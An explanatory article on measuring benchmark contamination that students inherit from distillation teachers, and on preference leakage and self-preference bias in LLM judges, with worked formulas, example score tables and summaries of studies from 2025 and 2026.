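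Testing on unseen tasks is more direct. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a student learned to give advice at decision points in software engineering tasks. Its accuracy on the training questions rose from 48.6 to 92.9 percent, but that gain could come from learning or memory. On 390 questions from tasks it had never seen, its average accuracy rose from 42.7 to 62.4 percent. This gain of about 20 points was less than half the gain on the training questions.

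### Two teachers and two tests

The ideal experiment for measuring inherited contamination needs two teachers that differ only in whether they saw the public test. A student of each teacher then takes the public test and a fresh test of equal difficulty, with questions written after all the models finished training. The effect of contamination is:

```
effect = [public(contaminated) − public(clean)]
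       − [fresh(contaminated) − fresh(clean)]
```

Here "contaminated" and "clean" refer to the student's teacher. These scores are invented:

| Model | Public test | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 48 |
| Student of the clean teacher | 62 | 60 |
| Student of the contaminated teacher | 74 | 64 |

The contaminated teacher's student leads the clean teacher's student by 12 points on the public test and by four on the fresh test, where it cannot have memorised anything. The contamination effect is therefore 12 − 4 = 8 points. Of the 24 points the contaminated teacher's student gains over the base model on the public test, 12 would have come from a clean teacher too, four come from a more general advantage of the contaminated teacher, and eight come from exposure to the test.

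The subtraction also corrects for the public test being slightly easier. Even without contamination, all three models in the table would have scored two points higher on it.

The estimate is noisy because it combines four scores. If the scores were independent, its standard error would be about three points with 1,000 questions in each test, and more than seven points with 164, the number in HumanEval. With 164 questions, an effect of eight points could easily be chance. Variation between training runs would add more noise.

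Contamination can also help on fresh questions, as it did when Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR. The formula would attribute nearly all of that gain to ability, which is reasonable for judging whether the model can solve MuSR puzzles but misleading if MuSR is supposed to measure reasoning in general.

Mansurov and colleagues ran half of this experiment. They compared students of clean teachers with students of benchmark-trained teachers, but only on the public tests, so the gaps they found may partly reflect differences in general skill.

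*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) made a similar comparison but varied the training data instead of the teacher. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean reasoning examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six benchmarks. The clean model averaged 42.5 percent on those benchmarks, and the contaminated one averaged 53.3 percent, almost 11 points higher. A third model, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2 percent, nearly 19 points above the first. Since a large amount of clean data raised the score more than leaked tests did, the size of a gain is weak evidence of its cause.

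### When the teacher has no clean twin

Outsiders cannot run the full experiment on a closed teacher, because it requires a second version of GPT-4 or Claude that had the same training except for the benchmark. Only the provider could make one, and to do so it would have to find and remove every copy and paraphrase of the benchmark, then repeat the training.

Another model, such as an open one with searchable training data or one released before the benchmark, could replace the clean twin, but it would probably be a weaker teacher. The fresh test would correct for that only if a better teacher raised the public and fresh scores by the same amount.

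Even when the teacher is closed, a developer can give the fresh test to both the student and its base model. In the invented example, the contaminated teacher's student scores 64 on fresh questions and its base model scores 48, a gain of 16 points. Memory of the public test's answers cannot explain this gain, although some of it could come from learning the format. On the public test, the student gains 24 points, eight more than on the fresh test.

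Those eight points may not come from the teacher, because instruction tuning can also bring out answers that the base model had already memorised. In that case, a student trained on an uncontaminated teacher's output would show the same gain, and the four-way comparison would subtract it. Without that student, nobody can tell whether the test content came from the teacher or the base model.

A new test also becomes less reliable once it is public, because later models can train on it. Yang and colleagues therefore call for one-time exams and suggest using weekly programming competitions such as those on Codeforces.

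### A limit on direct recall

If the training data is available, a developer can work out how much the known matches could have added to the score. Suppose a test has N questions, m of them appear in the data, and the student could already solve a share a of those m. Recall can then raise the score by at most:

```
maximum gain from recall = (m / N) · (1 − a)
```

Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca. If the student could solve none of the 21 before training, recalling all of them would add 21/164, or 12.8 points. If it could already solve 40 percent of them, recall would add at most 12.8 × 0.6 = 7.7 points. In that case, at least 12.3 points of a 20-point gain would have come from something other than recalling these problems.

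The real contribution is probably smaller than 7.7 points. Even after training on rephrased versions of all of HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B closed only about 70 percent of the gap between its original score and a perfect one. At that rate, the contribution would be 5.4 points. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also found that models sometimes get leaked questions wrong.

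However, this is a limit on direct recall of the matches that the search found, and it leaves out other ways in which the test could have raised the score:

- The search compared each HumanEval problem only with the most similar training example, and the GPT-4 judge can make mistakes, so there may be more than 21 matches.
- Practice on the 21 problems may help the student with others that use the same method.
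- The teacher may pass on test content through text that resembles no test question.
- The base model may have memorised parts of the test before the student saw any of the teacher's answers.

The limit is most useful when the overlap is small. In the same audit, 75 of MMLU's 14,042 questions matched WizardLM's data, so the overlap could add at most about half a point. But Spiesberger and colleagues, using a broader definition of a match, found at least one in Olmo 3's data for every MBPP problem. If the model could solve none of those problems beforehand, the formula would allow a gain of up to 100 points.

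### Vicuna's "90%"

These calculations only work for questions with a right answer. Many early claims about distilled chatbots relied instead on a judge's opinion of open-ended answers. The best known of these claims is that Vicuna had "90%" of ChatGPT's quality.

LMSYS had GPT-4 write the test, which had 80 questions in eight categories, including role play, estimation, programming and mathematics. For each question, GPT-4 then saw Vicuna's answer next to another model's and gave both a score out of 10. LMSYS added up the scores:

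| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The headline figure of 92 percent is the ratio of Vicuna's total marks to ChatGPT's in the last row. The scale was generous enough that even LLaMA-13B, a base model, got 74 percent of Vicuna's total. Vicuna's total also ranged from 638 to 704 depending on the model it was compared with, so the marks weren't independent measures of quality.

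Vicuna looks weaker when we count the questions on which it matched or beat ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 36 of the 80 questions (45 percent) and preferred ChatGPT's on the other 44. With so few questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for Vicuna's share runs from about 34 to 56 percent.

LMSYS acknowledged most of the weaknesses in its announcement, warning that GPT-4 is not very good at judging programming and mathematics, that language models make things up, and that the method is not yet rigorous. It also listed reasoning and mathematics among Vicuna's weak points. In a later paper, Zheng and colleagues tested the approach more carefully and found that strong model judges agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time on general chat.

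OpenAI made both GPT-4, the judge, and ChatGPT, Vicuna's main teacher. If GPT-4 rates answers higher when they sound like ChatGPT's, this would have helped Vicuna against LLaMA, whose answers did not, but not clearly against ChatGPT itself.

### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour students of related teachers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests, then trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. Both students started as base models, with no earlier instruction tuning that could have included another teacher's answers.

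The students competed in pairs on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805), and the teachers acted as judges. If WR(i, j) is the share of comparisons that student i wins when teacher j is the judge, the preference leakage score is:

```
AVG(i, j) = [ WR(i, i) + WR(i, j) ] / 2

PLS(i, j) = ½ · { [ WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j) ] / AVG(i, j)
                + [ WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i) ] / AVG(j, i) }
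```

Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60 percent of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40 percent when Gemini is. The average is 50 percent, and 60 is 20 percent higher than 50. If Gemini's student has the same win rates with the judges reversed, the score is 20 percent. Such scores are relative to the average win rate, not differences in percentage points.

| Student | Teachers, also the judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
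|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The effect is large in the four pairs that include Gemini and close to zero in the two that don't. GPT-4o and Llama may prefer similar answers. The score can't show which judge is biased. When there are no ties, the two students' win rates add up to 100 percent, so both halves of the formula depend on the same disagreement between the judges.

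Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge and teacher were related, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The average score was 23.6 percent when the judge and teacher were the same model, 8.9 percent when they were different models from the same series, and 2.8 percent when they came from different series by the same company.

The preference also persisted through a second round of distillation. When the researchers used the trained Mistral students as teachers for new Mistral students, the original judges still favoured the students descended from them, with scores of 19.3 and 22.3 percent. A developer who trains on an open dataset written by someone else's student model could therefore benefit from a judge's bias without using the judge's answers.

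When asked directly, the judges did no better than guessing at recognising their students. But a small classifier identified with 82.4 percent accuracy which of the three teachers a student had learned from, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The effect was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

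The evidence from public rankings is weak. Three sizes of Vicuna ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. Li and colleagues treat Vicuna as a student of GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 probably wrote most of Vicuna's original training data.

### Later tests of biased judges

Other researchers have questioned how much of a judge's apparent bias is real. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that when strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were often better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced it with another model's equally poor answer. The judge often still chose the poor answer, probably because it could not identify the right one. This uncertainty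 accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

This criticism applies less directly to preference leakage, because guessing by a judge pushes both students' win rates towards 50 percent and would not by itself make each judge prefer its own student.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a smaller but consistent effect across four open model families. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measured answer quality, and it made Qwen look very biased because Qwen's answers were the best. They instead compared how different judges rated the same family. All four families did better with a judge from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

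A related judge gave an average advantage of 6.7 points. The median gap between neighbouring models in one AlpacaEval top ten was 1.09 points, so a related judge could easily change the ranking. The order in which the judges saw the answers was a bigger problem, because swapping the two answers changed the verdict in 55.4 percent of cases. Awuni and colleagues averaged over both orders to correct for this.

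Familiar text may explain much of the family effect. Answers from a judge's own family were much more predictable to it, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61 percent. A distilled student trains on the teacher's text, so the student's answers may be predictable to the teacher too, although the study did not include distilled students. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), however, training made OLMo-2's stories more predictable but did not make the trained models more likely to pick the predictable story as the more creative one. The trained judges failed a basic competence check, so this is weak evidence either way.

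One small experiment looked for preference leakage in newer models and did not find it. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 scenarios of coaching advice for dental hygiene students, all written by Claude Sonnet 5. If the judge Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's text, its scores should have risen relative to those of GPT-6.1 Sol as the amount of that text grew. Of 14 comparisons, three showed a clear change in that direction and six showed a clear change in the opposite direction. No measure showed the expected change in both models.

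This does not rule out a bias. Even the smallest dataset came entirely from Claude, so any advantage could have been there from the start, and the experiment included no student trained on another teacher's data. GPT-6.1 Sol's marks were also unusual on several measures, which makes it a poor basis for comparison.

Hiding who wrote each answer and using detailed marking criteria don't seem to be enough to stop judges from favoring their own or related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, telling the judges who had written each answer changed their self-preference by only about 8 percent, so hiding the names achieves little. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that even with detailed criteria, most judges gave related models too much credit, though two Llama judges did the reverse on a set of health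 questions.

Choosing unrelated judges deals with the problem more directly. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, three judges from Google, Nvidia and Mistral graded students of other companies' models. They compared each summary with the source article, because comparing it with the teacher's summary would have rewarded imitation.

### What a developer would have to disclose

For outsiders to check a claimed gain, a developer would have to publish at least the following:

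- the exact base model and its score before distillation, with the same prompts and marking
- the teacher's name and version, and the same for any model judge
- the training data, including the prompts and seed examples, so that others can search it with better methods
- the decontamination rule and the number of matches it found
- the result for each test question, so that others can compare matched questions with the rest
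- scores on questions newer than the teacher and the base model, for both the student and the base model

Reports from 2025 and 2026 meet these conditions unevenly. *DeepSeek-R1* names the teacher and the decontamination rule but leaves out the base models' scores. The report on s1 includes baseline scores for its three main tests but not for the newer AIME 2025. The Olmo team published its training data, so outsiders could find the ZebraLogic puzzles in it.

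Some developers also publish a limit on overlap. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), the Tülu 3 team excluded any training dataset that overlapped with more than 2 percent of its evaluation suite, and the team's public code can search for overlap by exact text, sequences of words or embeddings. Direct recall from a dataset that overlaps with 2 percent of a test can add at most two points, but several datasets just below the limit could together add more.

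These cases come from unusually open projects and do not show what most developers do. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that few student-teacher pairs were publicly documented and most leaderboards lacked the information needed for controlled comparisons.

If the teacher is closed, the student's developer can't fully document possible contamination, even by publishing everything they have. For example, only Google could say whether the Gemini model that taught s1 had trained on the test questions.
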